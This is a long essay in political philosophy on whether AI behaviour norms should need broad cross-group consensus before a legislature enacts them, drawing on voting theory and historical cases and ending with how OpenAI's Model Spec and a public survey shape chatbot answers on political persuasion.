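In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that people need politics because they have to act together even though they disagree about what to do. Majority voting suits this situation because nobody has to pretend to agree, and each person's view has as much weight as it can have without outweighing anyone else's. Waldron argues that people also sincerely disagree about which rights there are, so preventing a majority from deciding on a right means treating one side's view as settled.

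If Waldron is right, the consensus-only rule limits voting to the questions where it is least needed. The legislature could ban sexual images of real people, which nearly everybody already opposes, but could not decide the questions that divide people.

A defender's best answer is that many AI questions do not need a common decision. Drivers must all keep to the same side of the road, but two people can use chatbots that discuss abortion differently. This answer works if a chatbot's behaviour affects only its user, but it fails for the image ban, since the person in the picture is usually somebody else. An opponent of abortion would say that the clinic norm also affects somebody besides the user, so people also disagree about whether everyone needs the same answer.

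### Majorities that change

McGann (2004) argues in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* that majority rule gives the worst-off minority more protection than any alternative because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn.

In an eight-member legislature where parties A and B have three seats each and party C has two, a law needs five votes under simple majority rule. Any two parties can supply them, so C is as useful a partner as A or B. If the threshold rises to six, A and B can still pass laws together, but C loses all its influence because it and one partner have only five votes. At seven, a law needs all three parties. C gains a veto, but so do A and B, and existing law stays in force until all three agree to change it. Requiring support within each group has the same effect as the threshold of seven.

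McGann imagines a person who knows nothing about her future position and wants to limit the worst that could happen to her. Her worst case is a very bad law, or the lack of a badly needed one, that she cannot find enough allies to change. She should therefore want the lowest workable threshold for changing the law. Buchanan and Tullock reached the opposite conclusion from a similar thought experiment, but they gave more weight to the harm from unwanted laws than to the harm from missing ones. Rae showed in 1969 that majority rule does best if the two harms are equal.

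Coalitions can also shift, because a party outside the governing majority can offer one of the governing parties better terms. This gives the majority a reason not to treat outsiders too badly. A small group that cares intensely about one AI norm can trade its votes on taxes or farming for support on that norm. McGann's examples include the Netherlands and Sweden, where legislatures decide by majority with few outside checks and politics has been fairly stable. Both countries elect their parliaments by proportional representation, which makes it harder for one party to win a majority of seats with a minority of votes.

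Shifting coalitions do not protect a minority where the same group wins on every issue. In Northern Ireland, the Ulster Unionist Party governed from 1921 to 1972, and the Catholic minority had almost no chance of breaking up its majority. A defender of group vetoes can fairly say that such vetoes are meant for places like this.

Shifting majorities can also produce a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Suppose three equal groups disagree about companion chatbots. One wants a ban or, failing that, age checks. Another wants age checks or, failing that, no rule. Privacy campaigners want no rule, but would prefer a ban to having to show identification. Age checks then beat no rule, no rule beats a ban, and a ban beats age checks. Each winner has exactly two-thirds of the votes, so even a two-thirds requirement would not stop the cycle.

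In *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988), the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found conditions under which no rival proposal can reach a 64% threshold against the average voter's ideal policy. They assumed that voters judge proposals by their distance from an ideal policy, and that these ideals are most common near the middle and steadily rarer away from it. If proposals differ in *n* respects, the largest share of the votes a rival can win is 1 − (*n*/(*n* + 1))^*n*, which is 50% for one respect, about 56% for two, and never more than about 63.2%.

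Caplin and Nalebuff's result is a formal argument for a threshold close to two-thirds, but it applies least to the questions at issue here. When opinion splits into separate camps, as it often does on contested subjects, the result guarantees nothing. Even where it holds, a high threshold protects the policy in the middle but may also protect an existing law far from the middle, if too few people can agree on a replacement.

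### Burdens and neglect

A veto lets a group stop a law that would burden it, but doesn't help a group that needs a new law. Suppose that employers use an AI system to score recorded job interviews, and that it rejects qualified applicants with a certain accent twice as often as other qualified applicants. People with this accent, who make up 12% of the population, want a norm allowing AI systems to score interviews only if their error rates are about equal across accents. A veto can't get them this norm, and nobody has proposed a law against them that they could block.

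In a population of 100, a norm supported by all 12 members of a group needs 39 votes from the other 88 people to win a simple majority, which is fewer than half of them. To win a two-thirds majority, it needs 55 of the 88, or nearly 63%. If only 50 of them are in favour, the norm gets 62 votes and fails under the two-thirds rule. Giving the group a veto does not help its members, because they already support the norm, and other groups with vetoes can block it.

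The political scientist Robert Dahl made the general point in 1956 that when protecting a right requires state action, a device that restrains the state also weakens the protection. Majority rule does not guarantee that a minority gets help either. If 88 of 100 voters are indifferent, the other 12 have to persuade them, trade votes with them or hope that a court will apply an existing discrimination law. But they need 16 fewer allies than under a two-thirds rule.

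A defender of the broad-support requirement could lower the threshold for norms that remedy a harm. Employers would then argue that the accent norm burdens them, and someone would have to decide whether to treat it as a remedy or a burden.

### Whom group vetoes have served

Calhoun's concurrent majority would have given the slaveholding South a veto but enslaved people none, although no group had more at stake. Part of his system existed in practice, because slave states had as many senators as free states until 1850. The House of Representatives voted in 1846 and 1847 to keep slavery out of territory taken from Mexico, but the measure failed in the Senate both times.

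Southern senators later made similar use of the filibuster, which lets a minority prevent a vote by prolonging debate. In 1922 they used it to stop an anti-lynching bill that the House had passed. Black Americans were the minority in need of protection, and they needed a law to get it. The Journal of Democracy article *When Should the Majority Rule?* points out that minority protections cover very different kinds of minorities, including some that already have considerable power.

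A fairer list of groups does not entirely solve the problem. Since the 1998 peace agreement, some decisions in the Northern Ireland Assembly have needed support from both unionists and nationalists, which protects each side from rule by the other. In 2015, a narrow majority of the Assembly voted for same-sex marriage, but the largest unionist party used this procedure to block it. Gay people had no such veto, and one would not have helped them because they wanted the law to change.

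### When a norm loses its support

Suppose that a norm passes with 70% support and later loses some of it. The consensus-only rule, as usually stated, covers how a norm becomes law but not what should happen next. If everybody votes, four possible rules give these results:

| Rule for keeping the norm | Support falls to 60% | Falls to 45% | Falls to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays until two-thirds repeal it | Stays | Stays | Goes |
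| Stays until a simple majority repeals it | Stays | Goes | Goes |
| Expires unless two-thirds renew it | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| Expires unless a simple majority renews it | Stays | Goes | Goes |

Requiring two-thirds for repeal is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the proposal. If support fell to 45%, a minority would keep in force a norm that most people reject. Letting a norm expire unless two-thirds vote to renew it best fits the principle that norms need broad agreement, but it would also end a norm that 60% still want. If the image ban expired this way, the people in the pictures would lose their protection even though most voters still supported it. Any third of the legislature could also demand concessions in return for renewal.

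The two simple-majority rules give the same results in the table but differ in who has to act. If a law has no expiry date, opponents have to get a repeal bill onto the agenda and pass it. If it has one, supporters have to pass a renewal, and they may fail because the legislature is busy or deadlocked. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so its opponents never had to win a vote on repeal. The risk of losing a law also grows with each renewal it needs. An AI norm with a 90% chance of being renewed every five years has only about a 66% chance of surviving four renewals.

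Expiry dates nevertheless suit AI laws, because technology can change the effect of a law while its wording stays the same. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines at the start of each conversation would do little for someone whose assistant listens all day in one continuous conversation. Supermajority rules make such a law harder to correct, and an expiry date forces the legislature to reconsider it. To be even-handed, the legislature could also vote again, after perhaps three years, on any norm that won a majority but fell short of two-thirds.

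The most workable compromise is probably to require two-thirds to pass a norm and a simple majority to renew it. This would end norms that most people have turned against and keep those that most people still want. It would not restore neutrality, because two countries where 60% of voters support the same norm could still have different laws if only one had ever reached two-thirds.

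## The objection that sorting questions is itself a political choice

Before anyone can vote on a norm, someone has to word it and choose the alternatives. Those choices can make the same subject look agreed or contested, so under the consensus-only rule they also influence whether the legislature may act at all. Critics argue that the rule therefore shifts power from majorities to whoever sorts the questions.

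At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. A chatbot will answer questions about abortion in some way, whether or not there is a law.
2. If the legislature makes no law because the question is contested, the present answers continue, and the people who like those answers get what they want for the time being.
3. Whether a question is contested depends partly on how somebody describes it, and people disagree about the right description.
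4. Whoever chooses the description can therefore settle the question without ever having to defend an answer to it.

Even supporters of restraint accept something close to the second step. In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1987) wanted the state to avoid enforcing any moral position on abortion, sexual conduct or killing animals for food. He admitted that this has the same effect as a law based on the view that people may do as they like in these areas. His defence was that the reasons differ, so somebody who thinks abortion is wrong can accept the restraint without accepting that abortion is permissible. This may help her to live with the law, but it does not change what the law allows. Nagel also understood why critics doubt that such restraint is impartial, because people who say the state should stay out of arguments about pornography often see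 nothing wrong with pornography.

Nagel thought restraint was impossible where the state itself has to act. The state cannot leave the death penalty or nuclear weapons to each citizen's conscience. The same is true of an AI system that the state runs. If a public health service has a chatbot, an official has to decide what it tells a pregnant woman about abortion, however divided the public is.

### Reasons for keeping an issue off the agenda

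In *Moral Conflict and Political Consensus* (1990), the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson distinguish principles of preclusion, which keep an issue off the political agenda, from principles of accommodation, which guide how people treat each other when they argue about an issue on the agenda. They hold that a principle of preclusion needs its own moral justification. Disagreement alone can hardly provide one, since people also disagree about taxes and war, and legislatures vote on both.

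Gutmann and Thompson prefer that citizens debate their moral disagreements rather than avoid them. *An Interview with Amy Gutmann* (2001) quotes their advice that citizens should deliberate, seek moral agreement where they can and keep respecting each other where they cannot. In *The purpose of deliberative democracy*, Thompson doubts that people can satisfactorily resolve a dispute over, for example, a health programme that excludes immigrants without arguing about justice.

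A defender of the consensus-only rule can accept much of this, because the rule stops a legislature from enacting a contested norm but not from discussing it. Legislators could debate the clinic norm for years and might find a version that both sides could accept. But they have less reason to spend time on a bill they don't expect to pass. Deliberation also often ends without agreement, and some voting rule then has to determine what happens.

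Thompson's later paper *Public Reason and Precluded Reasons* (2004) compares citizens who set aside their religious reasons in public decisions with a defence lawyer who does not tell the court everything she knows. He thinks such practices are justified if people need a binding collective decision, they make it in an institution that those bound by it can reasonably accept, and the institution depends on the exclusion to keep working.

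Thompson was writing about excluding reasons rather than whole subjects, but the conditions are a useful test for the consensus-only rule. The rule has trouble meeting the first, because its defenders often say that no collective decision is needed on how chatbots discuss abortion. It has more trouble meeting the last, because many legislatures have voted on abortion itself without breaking down, and it is hard to believe that a vote on what chatbots say about it would be worse.

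Thompson adds that people with more power have a greater duty of restraint. A lasting majority that rejects a minority's claim should look for ways to accommodate the minority on other matters. This is a less drastic way to protect minorities than a veto, but it depends on the majority's goodwill.

### Issues that nobody raises

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz thought that scholars who studied power only through decisions would miss an important part of it. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they defined nondecision-making as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. As a result, some grievances never come up for a decision.

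Their example came from a study of a small American town given the pseudonym Springdale. The town's school administrators had serious grievances but never raised them, so nobody had to reject their complaints. They kept quiet because they knew that rural values were dominant, that few professionals held leading posts and that the town traditionally decided everything by unanimous vote.

The unanimity tradition was only one of several reasons for their silence, so the case does not show what a demanding voting rule would do by itself. It does suggest how one could discourage people from trying. Applicants with an accent that hiring software misjudges might never ask for a law if they expected employers to block it. An observer who counted only failed bills would then conclude that there was no demand for one. (Legislative leaders can produce a similar silence by not scheduling a vote on a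 bill that most members support.)

Bachrach and Baratz distinguished nondecision-making from openly deciding not to decide, which gives defenders of sorting a partial answer. If an official declares a norm contested and publishes the reasons, people can see the decision and challenge it, so an open sorting procedure is better than an informal understanding that some subjects are hopeless. The answer is only partial because the official can sort only the norms that somebody proposes.

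Critics of the consensus-only rule sometimes speak as if someone must be using it to suppress issues. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that Bachrach and Baratz did not separate covert control from a general bias in how a community works. The two problems need different remedies. Publishing the sorter's reasons might expose a sorter who favours AI companies, but it would do little for people who stay silent because the threshold is too high.

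### Silence about slavery

Groups can have good reasons to avoid some subjects. In *Gag Rules or The Politics of Omission* (1988), Stephen Holmes compares political bodies to old friends who never talk about Israel because they want to remain friends. He argues that silence on a divisive subject can allow cooperation that would otherwise be impossible. A group's attention is also limited, and one bitter dispute may use up all its time. Sometimes an open argument would insult some members so deeply that they would never fully cooperate with the others again.

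These benefits are most likely if the group can do its other work without settling the subject, and if the people harmed by the silence agreed to it. Two friends who avoid talking about Israel meet both conditions, but the United States House of Representatives met neither when it tried to avoid talking about slavery.

In the 1830s, campaigners sent Congress many petitions against slavery. They focused on the District of Columbia because the Constitution clearly gave Congress power to legislate there. In 1836, the House voted 117 to 68 to set all such petitions aside without printing them, referring them to a committee or taking any further action. The committee that proposed this "gag rule" said it wanted to restore "tranquility to the public mind". Jenkins and Stewart (2003), in *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics*, also give a partisan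 motive. Martin Van Buren, soon to be president, wanted to hold the northern and southern wings of the Democratic Party together.

For a few years this worked inside the party, and Democrats from both regions strongly supported the rule. Outside Congress, the American Anti-Slavery Society grew from more than 400 chapters in 1835 to 1,350 in 1838 and over 2,000 in 1840, and the petitions increased from hundreds to thousands. John Quincy Adams, a former president serving in the House, kept finding ways to present them. In 1837 other members tried to censure him for offering one that appeared to come from slaves. They failed, but the House then voted that slaves had no right to petition it.

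Most white northerners had little sympathy for slaves, according to Jenkins and Stewart, but they cared about their own liberties. The gag rule let campaigners argue that slavery in the South depended on taking rights away from white people in the North. In *Causal inference and American political development* (2019), Jenkins and Stewart conclude that the rule backfired once people saw it as an attack on the right of petition. Many northern Democrats gave in to pressure from voters, and the House repealed the rule by 108 to 80 in December 1844. The Democrats had gained about 50 seats in the previous elections, which should have made the rule safer if members had voted by party.

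The Society was already growing quickly before 1836, so the rule may not have caused its later growth. In 1840 the House made the rule stricter, voting 114 to 108 not to receive antislavery petitions at all. Jenkins and Stewart estimate that about 20 members stopped supporting the rule because of this change alone. The rule might have lasted longer if its supporters had kept the milder version.

The consensus-only rule is milder still, since it would let a legislature receive and debate petitions about AI, so people who want a law on AI would have less reason to say it had silenced them. But they could still complain that nothing they said could lead to a law, and legislators who wanted to avoid controversy would be tempted to stop listening.

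Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois had a different plan for removing slavery from national politics. His Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854 let the settlers in each territory decide whether to allow it. The New York Review of Books recounts that the act made people angrier than ever and brought Abraham Lincoln back into politics. Douglas told the Senate that he did not care whether Kansas voted slavery "down or voted up", a remark that the historian Allen Guelzo quotes in *Lincoln's lessons for today's culture wars*. The voters would be white settlers, and the people they might enslave had no say.

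Michael Sandel's (1994) review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism* uses Stephen Douglas's position on slavery to challenge the idea that politics can set deep moral disagreements aside. Like Rawls, Douglas appealed to disagreement and social peace. Sandel asks how a follower of Rawls can oppose Douglas without relying on a moral view about slavery. One answer is that slavery violates the freedom and equality of citizens, political values that anyone in a democracy should accept. Sandel doubts that this answer was available in the 1850s, when American law still treated slaves as property.

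Few AI behaviour norms are nearly as serious as slavery, and a defender can say that a constitution should protect basic rights regardless of public opinion. But somebody then has to decide which AI questions involve a basic right. If a woman claims a right to accurate information about abortion, and her opponents claim that the unborn child has a right to life, calling the question "contested" leaves each claim with whatever protection it already has, so it does not treat the two as equally strong.

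### General and specific norms

The easiest way to get people who disagree about a norm to agree is to make it more general. Gabriel noticed this in AI ethics documents, and John P. Nelson makes the same point about fairness in *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). He cites a survey of more than 2,000 Americans by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, in which over 90% supported freedom of speech and gender equality, and over 80% supported privacy and the protection of minority interests.

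Suppose that 90 of 100 voters, spread evenly across all groups, agree that AI systems that score job interviews should be fair. Forty-five of them think fairness requires equal error rates for people with different accents. The other 45 think it requires the same pass mark for everyone, even if the software makes more mistakes about some accents. The general norm passes easily if the sorter puts it forward, but either specific norm would fail.

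If the general norm passes, a regulator or a court will have to choose one of the two meanings, and half of the norm's supporters will find they voted for something they oppose. Whoever sorts the questions can therefore give regulators more power by phrasing norms broadly, or limit legislation by insisting on details until agreement disappears.

Testing support only for the exact text of a bill would rule out slogans such as "AI should be fair", but every law leaves something to interpretation. For example, people who support the European ban on sexual images may still disagree about what a developer should foresee. So whoever sorts the questions still has to judge how much detail is enough.

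Nelson draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same surveys. He thinks widely shared values can guide AI policy if people work out together what those values mean in particular cases, and he wants American states to experiment. On this view, agreement on a specific norm often comes from legislating and learning from mistakes, so a legislature that waits for agreement before acting may never get it.

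### Separate votes and packages

The number of norms in a bill can matter as much as their wording. Suppose that a society has a religious group and a secular group with 50 voters each, and that the consensus-only rule requires two-thirds of all voters and 60% of each group. The religious group wants chatbots for children to refer questions about sex to parents. The secular group wants the same chatbots to teach evolution when a child asks where people come from. Each group dislikes the other's norm, but many members would accept it in exchange for their own. With invented votes, the results might be:

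| Proposal | Religious group (of 50) | Secular group (of 50) | All (of 100) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents norm alone | 45 | 10 | 55 | No |
| Evolution norm alone | 10 | 45 | 55 | No |
| Both together | 35 | 35 | 70 | Yes |

If the sorter treats the norms as separate questions, both are contested and the legislature can enact neither, but if she puts them in one bill, both become law. She can also defeat a popular norm by combining it with another, for example by adding the clinic norm to the ban on sexual images.

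Andrew Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, describes this as a choice between zooming in and zooming out. Nobody could reasonably reject laws against murder, but people can reasonably reject a law against abortion. The state gets two different answers if it asks about these separately, but a single answer covering both if it asks for one decision about what counts as murder. Lister considers a rule that would always divide policies into their smallest logically independent parts, but he expects people to disagree about which parts can be judged independently.

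A legislature could limit the sorter's discretion by requiring each bill to deal with one subject, as many American states do, but "chatbots for children" might still count as one subject or several. Splitting every package also prevents the vote trading that small groups often use to protect themselves. In the example, a strict rule against packages would leave both groups without the norm they care about most.

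### What each rule is compared with

The result can also change when nobody alters a word of any proposal. Suppose that a society has two groups of 50 voters and that everyone worries about AI systems that try to persuade people how to vote. Group A would prefer to ban such persuasion and Group B would prefer to label it. Each group would accept the other's rule before having no rule, so their rankings are:

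- Group A: ban, then labels, then no rule.
- Group B: labels, then ban, then no rule.

| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no rule | 50 for the ban | 50 for the ban | Unanimous for the ban |
| Labels or no rule | 50 for labels | 50 for labels | Unanimous for labels |
| Ban or labels | 50 for the ban | 50 for labels | Tied |

If the sorter asks voters which of the three options they like best, no option gets more than half. She can then report that the question is contested, and the society ends up with no rule, which is everybody's last choice. If she asks instead whether there should be a rule, everyone votes yes.

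The order of the votes matters too. If the sorter first holds a vote between the ban and no rule, the ban passes by 100 to 0. The ban is now the existing law, and labels would need two-thirds of the votes to replace it. They get only half, so the ban stays. If she had started with labels, labels would have stayed for the same reason. She can therefore choose the law by choosing which proposal comes first, even if every voter is honest and makes no mistakes.

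Some philosophers would solve the problem by starting from what everyone agrees on, that some rule is better than none. Lister examines this argument, which he calls the argument from higher-order unanimity, in *Public justification and the limits of state action* (2010). In his main example, reasonable people disagree about whether the state should redistribute wealth, but nobody can reasonably reject having some system of property rights. If redistribution is just a different system of property rights, both systems are better than none for everyone, and a democracy may choose between them by an ordinary vote. By the same reasoning, a simple majority would be entitled to choose between the ban and labels for AI persuasion, because everyone prefers some rule to none.

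Gaus's optimal eligible set works in much the same way. A legislature under the consensus-only rule could borrow the procedure. It would keep every proposal that has the required support when compared with having no law, then choose among those proposals by majority vote.

The first of two difficulties Lister raises is that people can describe the options differently, and so disagree about what having no law would mean. He gives the example of a state that punishes assault in public but not at home. A law against domestic assault forbids something new, but it also means that the state no longer treats somebody who defends a beaten wife as an attacker. It is not obvious which arrangement involves less state power. Similarly, a statute that shields AI developers from lawsuits over their chatbots' answers adds a law, but it reduces what the courts can force developers to do.

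The second difficulty is judging which policies are more coercive. If using state power needs everyone's agreement, then using more of it should arguably need everyone's agreement too. A ban on AI persuasion seems more coercive than labels. By this reasoning, everyone would have to prefer the ban to labels before it could become law. Not everyone would, so labels would become law even if most people preferred the ban. But some people would say that forcing a campaign to print words it did not choose is worse than forbidding it to use one kind of software. Lister is sympathetic to the view that redistribution is no more coercive than protecting property, and he thinks reasonable people will disagree about such comparisons.

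The procedure also gives people a reason to lie. If Group B pretends that it would rather have no rule than a ban, the ban fails the first test and labels win. If Group A then pretends the same about labels, both proposals fail, and the result is no rule, which everyone likes least. Private polls could make it harder for group members to coordinate their answers, but party leaders in a legislature could easily coordinate votes.

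### Whether the rule must pass its own test

The consensus-only rule is itself contested. Many thoughtful people, including Schwartzberg and Waldron, think majorities should decide contested matters. A legislature that adopted the rule over their objections would seem to be legislating on a contested matter, which the rule forbids.

Not everyone believes that a government is legitimate only if its principles are acceptable to people with different moral views. Nagel therefore asked why imposing institutions on that basis is any less partial than imposing a state religion. According to Lister, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a principle of avoiding disagreement defeats itself if it covers every disagreement and takes priority over everything else. Such a principle will be controversial, so by its own standard nobody may rely on it.

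The simplest reply is that the consensus-only rule covers only AI behaviour norms, not voting rules, so there is no contradiction in adopting it by some other procedure. This is logically sound, but Raz, and the philosopher David Estlund after him, doubted that there is an independent reason for such an exception. A defender who says it is wrong to impose a contested rule about chatbots has to explain why it is acceptable to impose a contested rule about chatbot legislation.

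She might answer that a limit on lawmaking does not force anyone to serve a goal they reject, because it only stops people from forcing others. Lister tests a general version of this answer using the example of someone who supports very broad free speech. If this person opposes a hate speech law because of a disputed ideal of personal autonomy, the principle requires them to ignore that reason, and they may then have to support a law they think is wrong. Defenders could avoid this by applying the principle only to reasons for state action. Lister finds this lopsided, because private moral reasons could then block laws but never support them.

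The answer is also weaker for norms that would protect people. An applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects is harmed even if the state has not coerced anyone.

Another reply, which Lister associates with Gaus and his coauthor Kevin Vallier, is that a law must be acceptable to everyone but the reasons for it need not be. The principle itself can then simply be true, even if some people reject it. This fits the consensus-only rule fairly well, since a vote counts people's support and not their reasons. On Gaus and Vallier's account, thinking about what everyone could accept is mainly a job for the designers of institutions. That accurately describes where the power lies, but it also supports the critics' point that a few designers make choices for everyone else.

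Estlund limited whose acceptance matters. He required political principles to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which excludes the vicious and the irrational. This requirement must itself be acceptable to all qualified people, and they must agree on who is qualified. He called a standard insular if every qualified person recognises that all qualified people, and only they, have the right to reject a law. A standard that counted only redheads as qualified, for example, would fail because many redheads would deny that only redheads should count.

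The list of groups with a veto under the consensus-only rule has the same problem. Suppose the list contains three groups, ranging from the most secular to the most religious, and each would give a veto only to itself and to groups close to it in outlook. The most secular and most religious groups would each leave out the other. Shortening the list to two neighbouring groups does not help, because each might want to add a different third group. Lister thinks this pattern is likely, since people near the edge of what others call reasonable tend to draw the boundary in a different place.

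Even full agreement would not prove that the list was right. The members of a religious sect might all agree that they alone should have a veto. Estlund accepted that many groups could pass this test, and he concluded that the correct standard must be true as well as acceptable. He also suggested that a person counts as qualified only if she accepts the correct standard. Lister objects that this settles the matter by definition, like giving a veto only to groups that support the consensus-only rule and then concluding that every group with a veto supports it.

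Nagel's own reply was less demanding. He thought a standard of impartiality meets its own test if people can defend and attack it with arguments that others can examine, even if some remain unconvinced. The consensus-only rule passes that test because there are serious public arguments on both sides, but so do many of the norms it is supposed to block. Nagel was willing to let majorities decide disputes about welfare payments and affirmative action, although reasonable people disagree about them. He reserved restraint for disputes that come down to a clash of personal convictions. A defender who borrows his reply would therefore have to let a simple majority legislate on hiring software and keep the consensus-only rule for subjects like abortion and sex.

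Majority rule faces the same regress. A society that adopts it by majority vote assumes the rule it is trying to justify, and every society has to start with some procedure that it did not choose by that same procedure. The self-defeat argument therefore does not show that the consensus-only rule is worse than its rivals, but it does show that defenders cannot present the rule as a neutral starting point that people with different political views already accept.

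The most practical reply is to fix the sorting rule in advance. Before anybody knows which norms will come up, the legislature could commit to testing the full text of each bill, allowing only one subject per bill, comparing every proposal with existing law before choosing among those that pass, and using a settled list of groups. It could even measure agreement with a numerical test. Whoever sorts the questions would then have much less room to tailor them to the answers they want.

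This would not remove the political choices, since people can reasonably dispute every item on that list. It would also be hard to keep the people who write the rule from predicting its effects. AI companies know that they often benefit when there is no law, and religious groups can guess which subjects will divide them from everyone else. But a choice made once, in public and for all future norms, is easier to challenge than a series of small decisions by an official. If the sorting rule won two-thirds of the vote and the support of each main group, the charge that the approach defeats itself would be much weaker, although a group left off the list of main groups could still question who drew up that list.

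The legislature would also need a way to correct the sorter. It could let a simple majority order her to reword a norm, split a bill or compare a different pair of options, because the new version would still need broad support to become law. Letting the same majority change the list of groups would be much riskier, since the majority could then remove any group that was blocking a norm it wanted.

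## Who decides the questions a legislature leaves alone

Suppose a volunteer on a mayoral campaign asks a chatbot for a leaflet that will win over retired homeowners by playing on their fear of higher property taxes. The legislature has passed no rule on tailored political messages because a proposed ban fell short of the required support. The chatbot's response then depends on the company that developed the model, the business that runs the chatbot, the volunteer's own settings, general liability law and the wishes of large customers.

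### One campaign leaflet

The developer decides first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a request much like the volunteer's. A user asks for social media posts that will stir up anti-government feeling among 18–25-year-olds in Great Britain by emphasizing their economic anxieties. The model should decline to write content meant to influence a particular demographic group, and offer posts about personal finance and the British economy for a broad audience. It should therefore also decline to write the volunteer's leaflet for retired homeowners, although she could ask for a persuasive one addressed to voters in general.

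Pretending to be a retired homeowner would not help her. In another of OpenAI's examples, a parent who is thinking of voting for one candidate asks the model to change their mind. The model should give general arguments for the rival and some facts of interest to parents, but not a tailored pitch, because otherwise anyone could get one by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. This protects voters from impostors, but it also gives a weaker case to people who sincerely want to hear the best one against their own view.

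OpenAI also has usage policies, which bind its customers rather than its models. The October 2025 version forbids political campaigning, so the volunteer might break her contract by handing out a general leaflet that the model wrote for her.

She may not be using OpenAI's own chatbot. Many businesses build products on its models and add standing instructions, which take priority over the user's. OpenAI gives these businesses "broad latitude" because it expects those that restrict their users too much to lose customers. A business could make its chatbot refuse all political requests. A political party could run a chatbot that argues only the party's side, since businesses may override the default of objectivity. Neither should be able to enable tailored manipulation, which OpenAI promises not to allow in any product built on its models, but OpenAI decides whether a leaflet about property tax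 counts as manipulation.

The volunteer might not know who made the decision that affected her, because users often cannot see a business's instructions. OpenAI promises to be open about the important rules in ChatGPT, but only encourages other businesses to do the same.

Some law applies even without a statute on AI. If the leaflet contains a false claim that the rival candidate took bribes, he can sue for defamation under rules that judges developed long before chatbots. In the United States, he would have to prove that whoever published the claim knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He would have a better case against the volunteer than against the developer. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him, partly because OpenAI warns users that its chatbot makes mistakes.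 But a leaflet aimed at pensioners can frighten them without containing a false sentence, and then nobody has a claim.

Fear of lawsuits may still affect how a company answers these questions. One of OpenAI's stated goals for the Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm, so its models may refuse requests that a court would allow.

Large customers can ask for changes too. A university that buys access for 50,000 students might insist on a version that stays out of local elections, and a developer that wants the contract has good reason to agree. The volunteer, who pays a small monthly fee or nothing, has no such influence.

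### What a user can change

In its Model Spec, OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside the company can override root rules, such as the one against creating hateful content about protected groups. System rules also bind businesses and users, but OpenAI can vary them between products or age groups. Instructions from businesses rank next, followed by those from users. Much of the Model Spec consists of defaults that businesses or users can change.

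A hint from the user is enough to change some defaults. A user who asks a model to talk like a realistic pirate does not also have to ask it to swear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives truthfulness and objectivity as examples of defaults that change only if the user asks outright. A user who wants only one side of the abortion debate should get it if she asks, but the model should not leave out the other side because of clues about her politics.

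The ban on erotica is a system rule, so users cannot change it, but OpenAI could lift it for adults and keep it for children. OpenAI already treats users differently by age. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for 13- to 17-year-olds.

These are statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, because training can lag behind the text or teach unintended behaviour. A user who is allowed to change a default may find that the model still follows it.

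Any OpenAI employee can propose an amendment, and staff from different parts of the company approve the final text. OpenAI reports, with some surprise, that staff can often reach real consensus, especially once they write down the trade-offs precisely. Gabriel found the opposite in AI ethics documents, where agreement depended on vague wording. But employees of one company probably have more in common than the citizens of a country, and an employee who can't accept the outcome can look for another job.

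OpenAI likens the Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs further rulings to settle hard cases. The comparison fairly describes how the document works, but it is less fair as a claim to authority, because OpenAI wrote the document, interprets it and can amend it without asking anyone else.

### What OpenAI did with the public's answers

OpenAI has tried to give outsiders some influence, but the people in its August 2025 survey never reviewed the Model Spec itself. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt. OpenAI's researchers chose the prompts, and a model wrote three of the four answers to reflect different opinions about the best reply. GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, ranked the answers according to the Model Spec, and the participants' rankings matched its rankings about 80% of the time.

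The result depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Model Spec. For example, the Model Spec requires models generally to fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", and OpenAI admits that different readings of this could produce different rankings. The ranking model was also trained on data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people usually like, regardless of what the Model Spec required. The 80% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing between two answers would match a participant half the time.

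Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The gaps included political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English. An average across this sample cannot establish cross-group support within any one country.

The researchers turned disagreements into proposals for changing the Model Spec and sent them through OpenAI's internal review. Proposals were less likely to succeed if they affected rules at higher levels of authority, which users cannot change themselves. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a seller of AI services, one successful proposal clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the subject or politician.

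OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals. Many participants wanted models to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI considered the risk of large-scale, individual targeting too great. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed with the aim but wanted to do more research and product work first.

Neither proposal was in the Model Spec by the end of October 2025. Models still had to refuse tailored political messages and erotica outside contexts such as science, history and art. OpenAI wrote, however, that it was exploring how to let users generate erotica in age-appropriate contexts. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but the company later postponed the launch.

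OpenAI had a good reason to be cautious about political targeting. Participants judged individual answers, and one tailored leaflet can look harmless even if a million would not. But if a legislature declined to ban such messages because too few people agreed, OpenAI's users would still face a similar ban from the company, which many of the people it consulted did not want.

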